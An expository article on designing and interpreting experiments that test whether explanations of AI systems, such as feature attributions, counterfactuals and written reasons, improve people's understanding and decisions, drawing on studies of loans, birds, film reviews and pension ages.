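# How to test whether explanations of AI systems improve people's judgements

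## What a study of explanations has to show

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems, including large language models, turn an input into an output using a very large number of learned numerical settings, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those settings. Researchers therefore produce explanations, meaning any information a person receives about how or why an AI system produces its outputs, beyond the outputs themselves. The person might be a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis, an engineer looking for a fault, or someone whose bank has rejected their application.

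A good explanation should leave the person who receives it with true beliefs about the system, and with about as much confidence in those beliefs as is warranted. Testing whether it does requires experiments with people, because the result depends on them as well as on the software. These experiments are harder to design than they look, partly because "explanation" covers very different things.

### Four explanations of one refused loan

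In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) used a public set of 614 loan applications to build a model that approves or refuses loans. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right about 83% of the time on applications it had not seen. The researchers then asked 288 people online to approve or refuse applications. Some worked alone, some saw the model's prediction, and some saw an explanation as well.

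One kind of explanation was a feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. Cau and Spano drew the scores as bars, one for each fact about the applicant, green for approval and purple for refusal, with longer bars for stronger influence. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local attributions, which apply to a single case like this one, from global attributions, which describe the whole model. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a coloured overlay called a saliency map.

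Other participants saw the three applications in the training data most similar to the current one, with the model's prediction for each and the differences highlighted. The screen showed nothing about how the model works, so participants had to infer the pattern themselves.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells them they would have got it with an income of £45,000. There are usually several such changes, and the smallest is not always the most useful to know.

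Finally, the applicant might get a written reason, such as "the repayments would take up too much of your income". Language models produce these readily. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before answering, among the main kinds of explanation. Written reasons are easy to read, but they can describe the computation behind the answer inaccurately.

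All four explanations could accompany the same refusal, and the applicant would learn something different from each. A bar chart might show that savings mattered a lot without showing how much more the applicant needed. A counterfactual gives one amount that would have been enough, but doesn't show whether a smaller or larger amount would also have been enough.

### From explanation to decision

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) adopt a simple model from earlier work, in which explanatory information produces understanding, and understanding serves a further goal such as fairness or human oversight. An experimenter needs a more detailed model, in which the explanation changes what a person believes about the system, and that belief and the person's confidence in it together influence a decision. For example,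 a loan officer reads that low savings weighed heavily in a refusal. She comes to believe that the system would approve the same applicant with more savings, feels fairly sure of it, and decides whether to override the refusal. Her mental model of the system is the whole set of such beliefs, which she uses to predict and interpret its behaviour.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. For example, a correct explanation can produce a false belief. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is older and better paid, and that a balance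 above $14,000 would be at least as good as exactly $14,000. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false even though the counterfactual explanation is formally correct, and she cannot tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank uses. Günther and colleagues propose adding a plain statement of where the advice holds. For one model trained on German credit data, the statement includes a warning that few applicants would guess, that the advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

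Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found the same gap in an experiment. They wrote the simulated AI's rule themselves, so they knew which explanations were correct. Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct explanations, only some could predict the AI's outputs well above chance, and 14 could describe the rule.

People's confidence can be wrong whether or not their beliefs are true. Psychologists speak of an "illusion of explanatory depth", which *Information That Matters* (2024) describes as people overestimating their own understanding. Someone may also hold a true belief too weakly to act on it. The relevant standard is calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Asking people how well they understood is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues,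 self-ratings tracked people's ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct, which users outside the laboratory cannot check.

A study also has to show that understanding a model leads to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, except for one deliberately unusual flat, but the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. People who saw the simple, transparent version were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no more inclined to follow it when doing so would have helped. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients were also worse at correcting an inflated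 price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. This was likely due to information overload, since the difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd layout.

Good decisions, for their part, do not prove good understanding. A loan officer who copies a usually accurate model will usually be right, and needs no beliefs about how it works. Cau and Spano's participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, yet the accuracy figures leaned in favour of counterfactuals. (The effect missed the significance threshold that Cau and Spano had set, so it is only a hint.)

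Researchers disagree about how much the middle of this chain matters. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves performance on a specified decision. They regard the ability to predict a model's output as a proxy only weakly tied to the purpose of explanations. The apartment experiments support their view, since prediction improved but decisions did not. But a study that measures only decisions cannot show where an explanation failed. If loan officers do no better with an explanation, they may have misread it, or they may have understood it but not trusted themselves to act. Speith and colleagues add that some goals, such as human oversight, require certain people to understand the system. They suggest treating understanding as a set of abilities, such as predicting, explaining or intervening, because experimenters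 can test abilities. Guo and colleagues' framework also allows for this, since a researcher can restate a decision problem so that it scores beliefs instead of actions.

### Faithful, understood or liked

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three separate questions as one.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drives the system's output, regardless of how people interpret it. Some papers call this correctness or fidelity.

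A person's judgement of a system is faithful if their belief matches how the system behaves or decides and their confidence is calibrated. The applicant with the savings plan had a faithful explanation but formed an unfaithful judgement. Haufe and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a disease is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Many popular attribution methods will then give age a score above zero, and the output does depend on age. But a doctor who concludes that the model has found older patients to be at greater risk has misunderstood it.

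Whether a person likes an explanation is the easiest of the three to measure. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an assistant that taught chess concepts, and argue from the results that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. If so, almost any new explanation will do better than no explanation in a study that measures only satisfaction. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants went through 32 loan scenarios and chose which of two pieces of feedback was more useful to the customer. This is a fair test of preference, the subject of the paper's subtitle, but it cannot show that a customer would understand the bank's model any better.

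### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels, and most later work uses its terms.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, or a part of it. For the loan model, the bank's own officers would work on the bank's applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well explanations written by humans help people do the same task. Success is strong evidence that the explanation works for this purpose, but much weaker evidence that it works for other users or tasks. Such studies are also slow and expensive.

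Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, often with lay participants. In Cau and Spano's experiment, for example, participants had little experience of approving loans and earned a bonus of £0.12 for each correct decision. The model was wrong on three of the eight scored applications, well above its normal error rate, because Cau and Spano wanted to see whether people would follow its wrong predictions. That makes sense in an experiment, but the accuracy figures don't predict how accurate decisions would be at a bank. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) chose a loan task partly because most laypeople know the setting and can draw on their own knowledge, but that knowledge also lets them guess an answer without learning anything from the explanation.

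Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several tasks for this level. In two of them, people predict what the system will output, or work out what change to the input would alter the output. These tasks test what people believe about the system. In another, people see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures only which explanation they prefer. So "tested with people" can mean quite different things at this level.

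Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a score, for instance by deleting the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Such scores are easy to compute and repeat, and they can reveal an unfaithful explanation before researchers test it on people, but they cannot show that anyone understands the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered them most appropriate once human experiments had already validated the type of model or explanation. Computed faithfulness has since proved to be only loosely related to human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule was that the claim should match the type of evaluation, so a paper with only a computed score should claim only an improvement in that score.

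### How many papers test with people

Papers on explainability often break that rule. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to examine 617 of them from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, for 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. The model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of 25 spot checks, which is decent, but the sample was small and spread over 20 different questions. The review didn't cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey by the same team, about 12% had run a user study, and 44% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

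*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure, 0.7%. Of the 18,254 papers found through a keyword search, 253 mentioned some kind of human testing in their titles or abstracts, and 128 had actually done it. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because the search paired "human" and "user" with words like "experiment", "evaluation" and "interview" but not with "study", so the phrase "user study" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would only bring the figure to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers in which one in five had evaluated with users. For machine-learning research, roughly one in nine is the more reliable figure, and it includes studies that asked people only what they liked.

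### Agents that act over many steps

Suh and colleagues cite another count, by Wells and Bednarz, who found that 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning had no user testing. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that takes a series of actions, by trial and error. A lender might train one to manage a customer's credit month by month. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, such as raising the credit limit when the customer has a low balance and no missed payments. The reward function gives the numerical score that the agent is trained to accumulate over time, perhaps interest earned minus money lost. An episode is one complete run, here from the day the account opens to the day it closes. A bar chart explaining a single raised limit covers one action in an episode that may last for years.

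## Asking people to predict what the model will do

A loan officer who understands the bank's model should be able to predict what it will do with an application she hasn't seen it handle. Researchers can check her prediction by running the model, so they don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of how well she understands it. They call this test simulation, because the participant has to work out in her head what the model would do, and they call a model simulatable if people can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

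### Two kinds of simulation

In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output for a new input. With the loan model, she first studies some past applications, each with the model's decision and perhaps an explanation. The experimenter then takes these away and shows her a new application without the decision, and she answers "approve" or "refuse". Her answer is right if it matches the model's decision, even if that decision is bad. Details vary between studies. Baer and colleagues, for example, gave participants 20 practice trials, showing the AI's actual answer after each, then 20 scored trials without it.

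In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an application, the model's refusal and perhaps an explanation. She then sees the same application with something changed, such as a larger savings balance, and predicts whether the model would still refuse it. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a harder version, in which the participant has to find a change that would turn the refusal into an approval. Researchers use both versions, but the scores from the two are not comparable, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no predictions right, whereas a random change to an application has no fixed chance of reversing the decision.

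People can predict some outputs without any help, so the usual measure of an explanation's effect is the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If officers predict 62% of decisions correctly without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanations misled people.

### Why prediction is evidence of understanding

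Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations mainly where nobody can specify or test in advance everything that matters. A bank cannot list every application on which its model might go wrong, so its staff have to anticipate what the model will do in cases that the tests left out. Simulation tests that ability by asking people to predict the model's output on a sample of cases. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats simulation as evidence, with caveats, about both faithfulness and intelligibility. People should predict badly if an explanation misdescribes the model or if they cannot follow it, so a bad score does not show which of the two went wrong.

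People can also predict a model's decisions well while misunderstanding how it works. Suppose the model relies on income, but an officer believes it relies on postcode. If richer applicants live in certain postcodes, she will often be right. Only an application that separates the two, such as one from a rich applicant in a poor district, will expose her mistake. Counterfactual tests, which change one fact at a time, do this more reliably than new applications picked at random. But people can do well on these tests too without understanding the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to altered questions, and when the alteration was slight, many succeeded by expecting the same answer again.

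A wrong prediction does not prove that someone has misunderstood the model. A person may know that a model multiplies each of six facts by a weight and adds up the results, and still get the sum wrong. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) mention other ways to show understanding, such as naming the factors that mattered or reconstructing the explanation from memory. Better predictions also do not necessarily lead to better decisions, and they did not in the apartment-price experiments.

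### An experiment to isolate the explanation's effect

Several groups had run simulation tests by 2020, but their procedures made it hard to tell what the explanations had contributed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to isolate that contribution. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with text or tabular data. For the text, a neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, with about 81% accuracy. For the tabular data, a network used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 83% accuracy.

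The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, with the true answer and the model's output for each but no explanations.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation of each output.
4. They put everything away again and made a second set of predictions for the same inputs as in phase 2.

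The gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

The counterfactual test had only two rounds. In each, participants saw 16 or 32 inputs, along with the true answer, the model's output and an edited version of each input. They then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the model's output for the original input. A program made the edits, swapping a few words of a review for similar ones or changing up to three facts in a census record.

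Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation in each test:

- LIME approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum, and lists five features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model's output will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of reference cases, with scores for the features that made it similar. It requires a model built to classify inputs in this way.
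- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that end with the output flipping.
- Composite combines the other four.

### Four ways to get a misleading score

A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability for the output it explains, so anyone who sees the explanation can read off the model's output. Hase and Bansal therefore never tested participants on an output whose explanation they had seen. Three earlier studies had used the same items for explanations and for testing.

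Researchers call this problem leakage, and it is not always so obvious. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, counted a written explanation as leaking if a reader could work out the output from the explanation alone. With a language model as the reader, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% in a set of sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues did not consider such explanations bad, and a good reason for an answer usually suggests the answer. They computed the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then averaged the two figures with equal weight. Suppose 90 explanations out of 100 leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten raise it by 2. The ordinary average gain is about 27 points, and the adjusted gain is 16.

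Even when explained and tested items are kept apart, an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model works. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a classifier's outputs under code names such as "Class_0", so that they could not simply use their knowledge of the subject. The researchers then added a dummy explanation that only linked each code name to its real meaning, for example "surgeon". It scored higher than all the genuine explanations of the same type.

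Another error is to compare explained examples with no examples at all, since people learn a good deal about a model just by watching it. Hase and Bansal showed the same 16 examples in both learning phases for this reason. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021), participants predicted whether a system that answers questions about pictures would get a question right. Two random examples of the system's answers raised their accuracy from 58.0% to 62.3%, and two carefully chosen ones raised it to 64.9%. Random examples therefore gave more than half of the improvement that chosen ones did.

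The baseline in Hase and Bansal's own experiment has a gap. Every participant went through the material without explanations first and with them second, and no group did both rounds without explanations. Practice, or a second look at the 16 examples, could account for part of any gain. (They did check that their main results were not just low first scores drifting back up towards the average.)

Testing people on equal numbers of cases the model gets right and wrong prevents them from scoring well just by knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, and is right about 80 of the 100 people in a test. A participant who knows nothing about the model, but can always tell who earns more than $50,000, gives the true answer every time. She matches the model whenever it is right, so she scores 80% and appears to understand it well. If the experimenter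 instead picks 100 people so that the model is right about 50 and wrong about 50, the same strategy scores 50%, no better than chance.

This also works for a participant who makes mistakes. Let *a* be the probability that she gives the true answer, and *m* the share of test items on which the model is right. With two possible outputs, she matches the model when both are right or both are wrong:

expected score = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*)

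When *m* is one half, the score is one half whatever the value of *a*. Subtracting a baseline is no substitute for balancing, because explanations can teach people about the task instead of the model. Participants might learn from them which jobs pay well, for instance, and become better judges of income:

| How often the participant knows the true answer | Expected score, model right on 80 of 100 | Expected score, model right on 50 of 100 |
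|---|---|---|
| 70%, before explanations | 62% | 50% |
| 90%, after explanations | 74% | 50% |
| Apparent gain | 12 points | 0 points |

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that one model's written reasoning helped a language-model judge predict other models' answers as well as that model's own, so part of the gain must have come from information about the task.

Hase and Bansal balanced their tests between right and wrong outputs of each kind. In the counterfactual test, they also made half of the edits change the output, so participants gained nothing by always expecting the same answer. Experimenters who cannot choose their items this freely can correct the score afterwards. Alipour and colleagues calculated participants' accuracy separately for the cases the system got right and the cases it got wrong, then averaged the two. A participant who always expects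 the system to be right scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%.

Balancing has a limit because the formula assumes that the participant's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and both may get the same odd cases wrong. Poché and colleagues gave language models only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The language models scored above 70% on several balanced datasets, where perfect knowledge of the true answers would have given 50%. In a balanced set of 100 items, the model being predicted gets 50 right and 50 wrong, so a predictor that scores 70% must share at least 20 of the 50 errors, even if it matches every correct answer. Experimenters should therefore measure the score without explanations, even in a balanced test, and not assume that it is 50%.

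Participants who may skip questions can look better at predicting the model than they are. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes coverage, how often people think they can predict the model, from precision, how often they are then right. *Anchors*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports a user study in which their rule-based explanations let people predict with higher precision and less effort. Precision on its own favours narrow rules. A participant who answers only the ten questions out of 100 to which a rule clearly applies, and gets nine right, has a precision of 90%. If she also has to guess at the other 90 and gets half of them right, her overall score is 54%.

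Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by requiring an answer to every question. But declining to answer can be good judgement, and experimenters who require an answer will miss it unless they also ask how confident the person is.

### Few clear gains

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses, 1,103 in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for text and 71% for tabular data. The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points. The text and tabular columns combine both tests, and the columns for each test combine both kinds of data. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

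| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25* | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

LIME helped with tabular data and Prototype helped in counterfactual tests. The other 18 changes are indistinguishable from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the explanations are useless. For example, the 95% interval for Decision Boundary on text runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 11. The two positive results are also less certain than they look. Twenty comparisons at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average even if no explanation had any effect, and neither result (p = .014 and p = .032) would remain significant after a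 strict correction for this. The safest reading is that none of the five methods made these models reliably easy to predict.

One question suggests how explanations can help. The text model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and still did after "sucks" was replaced with "bothers". LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit did not change. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

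In another case, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive, then switched to negative when an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating. The rule no longer applied once the word was gone, and it didn't show whether the rating depended on that word. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were right.

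Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

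### Rules, weights and memory

Some of the students found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict, so a forward test partly measures memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues studied this with 340 people online. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes of each, and explained each network with a simpler model that approximates it. One group saw weights to multiply by the attributes and add up. Another saw rules in the form of a decision tree, which branches on whether an attribute is above some threshold. A third group saw weights on some trials and rules on others.

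Each participant did 40 forward trials, seeing the network's answer after each, and then 40 counterfactual trials of the kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In the counterfactual trials, participants tried to flip the network's output by changing one attribute with a slider. The explanation was on the screen in only some trials.

In the forward test, people who had learned rules did much better when they could see them (78.7% against 63.9% for mushrooms, and 74.8% against 63.9% for wine). Seeing the weights made no significant difference to people who had learned weights, which suggests that weights are easier to remember. Neither format was better overall. When people couldn't see the explanation, they did better with weights than with rules on wine (72.3% against 63.9%). When they could see it, they did better with rules than with weights on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), probably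 because the mushroom data suit a simple weighted sum less well and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. Participants had seen the explanation in other trials, and the study had no group that never saw one, so it measures the benefit of having the explanation in view rather than simulatability gains.

In the counterfactual test, people scored higher on wine with weights (43.6%) than with rules (26.8%), but there was no significant difference on mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are inherently harder than forward ones. That is plausible, since people have to reason backwards from the output they want, but the scores alone don't prove it, because only the forward test gives people a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

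The low score for rules may not be entirely the participants' fault either. People who used rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed for the thresholds in the tree. But the tree only approximates the network, whose threshold may be further along the slider. Someone who read the tree correctly and moved the slider just past its threshold could therefore fail where a larger move would have succeeded.

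Some people hardly consulted the explanation. When 24 students thought aloud in a preliminary study, some repeated a change from an earlier trial, whether or not it suited the new case. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of participants' reasoning to the main experiment and estimated that the rules group did this in about 43% of the counterfactual trials. The researchers also excluded 300 other recruits who failed a comprehension check, so the results leave out many people who struggled with the explanations from the start.

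## What the explanation is compared with, and how many participants are needed

The size of a simulatability gain depends on what the group without explanations is given. People in that group might have no AI, see only the AI's outputs, or read a text that looks like an explanation but contains no information. The same explanation can look very useful compared with one of these conditions and useless compared with another.

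| What the comparison group gets | What a difference in scores then measures |
|---|---|
| No AI | The AI's advice and the explanation together |
| The AI's output alone | The explanation, plus any effect of having something extra to read |
| Unexplained examples of the AI's outputs | What the explanation teaches beyond what people learn by watching the AI |
| A placebo, meaning an explanation with no information in it | The explanation's content |
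| A deliberately wrong explanation | The benefit of a right explanation plus the harm of a wrong one |
| The same explanation, made less correct by degrees | How much correctness matters, and at what point |

### Separating the advice from its explanation

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people in four equal groups to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group worked alone, one saw an AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw it with a wrong explanation. The AI's answer was always right. People working alone classified 60.8% of the buildings correctly, compared with 87.9% for those who saw only the answer and 92.5% for those who also saw a correct explanation. A study that compared only "no AI" with "explained AI" would have found a gain of almost 32 percentage points, but about 27 of those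 came from the answer alone and fewer than five from adding the explanation.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) also compared people's decisions with no AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further.

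Even the gain from having an AI can come partly from expecting it to help. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish research centre FCAI, describes an experiment in which people did a letter-recognition task once alone and once supposedly with an AI's help. They did better when they thought they had help, even if the researchers had told them that the AI was unreliable. People in a "no AI" group don't have this expectation, so comparing AI users with them overstates what the advice itself contributes.

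In a study of understanding, the comparison group should also see examples of the AI's outputs, as Hase and Bansal's participants did. A weak comparison can make almost any explanation look good. In many of the 128 papers with human testing that Suh and colleagues found, participants chose between the new explanation and a plainly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

### Explanations with nothing in them

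If one group reads explanations and the other reads nothing, the groups differ in more than the information they receive. A reason can sway people even if it contains no information. In a well-known experiment from the 1970s, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 93% if she said she had to make copies, which explained nothing, and 94% if she said she was in a rush.

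Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Four of the ten people given real explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given placebo explanations, such as the statement that the app needed her details because the algorithm needed them. None of the ten people given no explanation chose it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The placebo also gave people some reason to follow the recommendation, because one sentence assured them that the recommended meal would give the best result. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her.

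A larger study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), measured what people learned. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends mainly on how long the person will live. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best ages according to an online calculator. A third saw nothing else. Another third also saw a placebo explanation, such as that starting at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest also saw a real explanation, such as that this person would live a long time and should therefore start later to get higher payments.

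Everyone then did ten test cases without explanations. The average error was 2.52 years for people who had seen real explanations, 2.87 for those who had seen only the answers and 3.05 for the placebo group. The difference between real explanations and placebos was statistically significant (p = .0025, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true effect). The advantage of real explanations over answers alone was smaller and not significant (p = .073), although it was significant when the researchers scored people by the bonuses they earned (p = .036).

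The placebo group's slightly larger error may be due to chance (p = .47), or the empty text may have used up some of the 7.5 minutes of practice time. Without the group that saw only answers, nobody could tell how much of the 0.53-year gap came from real explanations reducing error and how much from placebos increasing it. Both groups are therefore worth including if the budget allows.

Shymanski and colleagues also concluded that placebo explanations were equivalent to no explanations, because the data ruled out a difference of half a year or more. But real explanations beat no explanations by only 0.35 years, so the test would have treated an effect of that size as equivalent to none.

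Another kind of placebo is the explanation of a different case. Swapping explanations keeps the length, tone and vocabulary the same, which is hard to do with a specially written placebo. However, a swapped explanation makes claims about the wrong case, so it may mislead people as well as fail to inform them.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to find out why explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy. The experiments used language models in place of human readers, and the extra confidence came from the presence of a text rather than its content.

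### Explanations that are wrong

Spitzer and colleagues' fourth group saw the right answer with an explanation that described features of another style. They classified 86.0% of the buildings correctly, significantly fewer than people given correct explanations, who got 92.5% right. People given only the answer got 87.9% right. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from correct explanations helping rather than wrong ones doing harm, though differences this small are uncertain in groups of 40.

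The participants then classified six more buildings without AI. Those who had seen wrong explanations averaged 63.3% correct, compared with 51.3% for people who had never had an AI. People who had seen only the AI's answer averaged 65.4%, and those who had seen correct explanations averaged 72.5%. The difference between wrong and correct explanations was not significant (p = .085).

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs. The AI named the right species for six of them. Some participants also saw the three training photographs that the model treated as most similar. The researchers counted this explanation as wrong if at least two of the three showed a species other than the one the AI had named. Non-experts identified 49.3% of the birds when the explanation was right and 36.7%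 when it was wrong.

Experts sometimes did better with a wrong explanation. When they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the explanation was wrong, but only 29% of the time if it was right. They probably took three pictures that didn't match the AI's answer as a warning, whereas three that matched made its mistake look well founded. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, and the explanation counted as wrong showed three Tennessee Warblers, the correct species.

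These explanations came from a real model, so right and wrong ones accompanied different photographs. Some of the non-experts' 13-point gap may therefore be due to differences in how hard the birds were to identify. Spitzer and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model write both a right and a wrong explanation.

Cabitza and Natali (2024) also paired correct advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced people. But Baer and colleagues point out that all three experiments measured how well people did the task with the AI's help. A wrong explanation could lower their performance by making them distrust the AI, without changing what they understand about it. The experiments also treated explanations as either right or wrong, while real explanation methods are usually right to some degree.

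One way to study degrees of correctness is to compare existing methods, which differ in how faithful they are. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested several feature attribution methods on 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that their usefulness varied widely between scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, the experiment showed no clear link between computed correctness and people's ability to predict the AI, and on some datasets people did worse with the more correct methods. But the pictures these methods produce also differ in complexity and in how much they highlight, so a more correct picture could have done worse just because it was harder to read.

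### What participants already know

A keen birdwatcher can identify a warbler without looking at an AI's explanation. If she does, her answer contains no information about the explanation's quality. In a study with many people like her, a good explanation and a bad one will score about the same.

Intuition can have the same effect as expertise. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. They gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. Participants tended to keep their own first choice.

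Researchers can measure prior knowledge and account for it. Morrison and colleagues gave participants a bird identification test and analysed experts and non-experts separately. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem had to give it before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers can also choose a subject few people know well, as Shymanski and colleagues did with Social Security.

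The most thorough solution is to invent the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used mazes with a simulated AI that was right exactly 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy of 83.5%. The explanation traced the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. An invented task gives researchers full control, but explanations of real systems rarely make a mistake so obvious.

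### Correctness by degrees

Baer and colleagues wanted to control exactly how correct an explanation was, in a task where no participant could have prior knowledge. They generated curves of 200 points, each a random walk (a line that drifts up and down by chance) with a peak or a valley added over 30 consecutive points. Curves with an added peak were Class A, and curves with an added valley were Class B. The random walk itself had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not tell from the curve alone which one had been added. The researchers presented the classes as an AI's decisions, although there was no AI.

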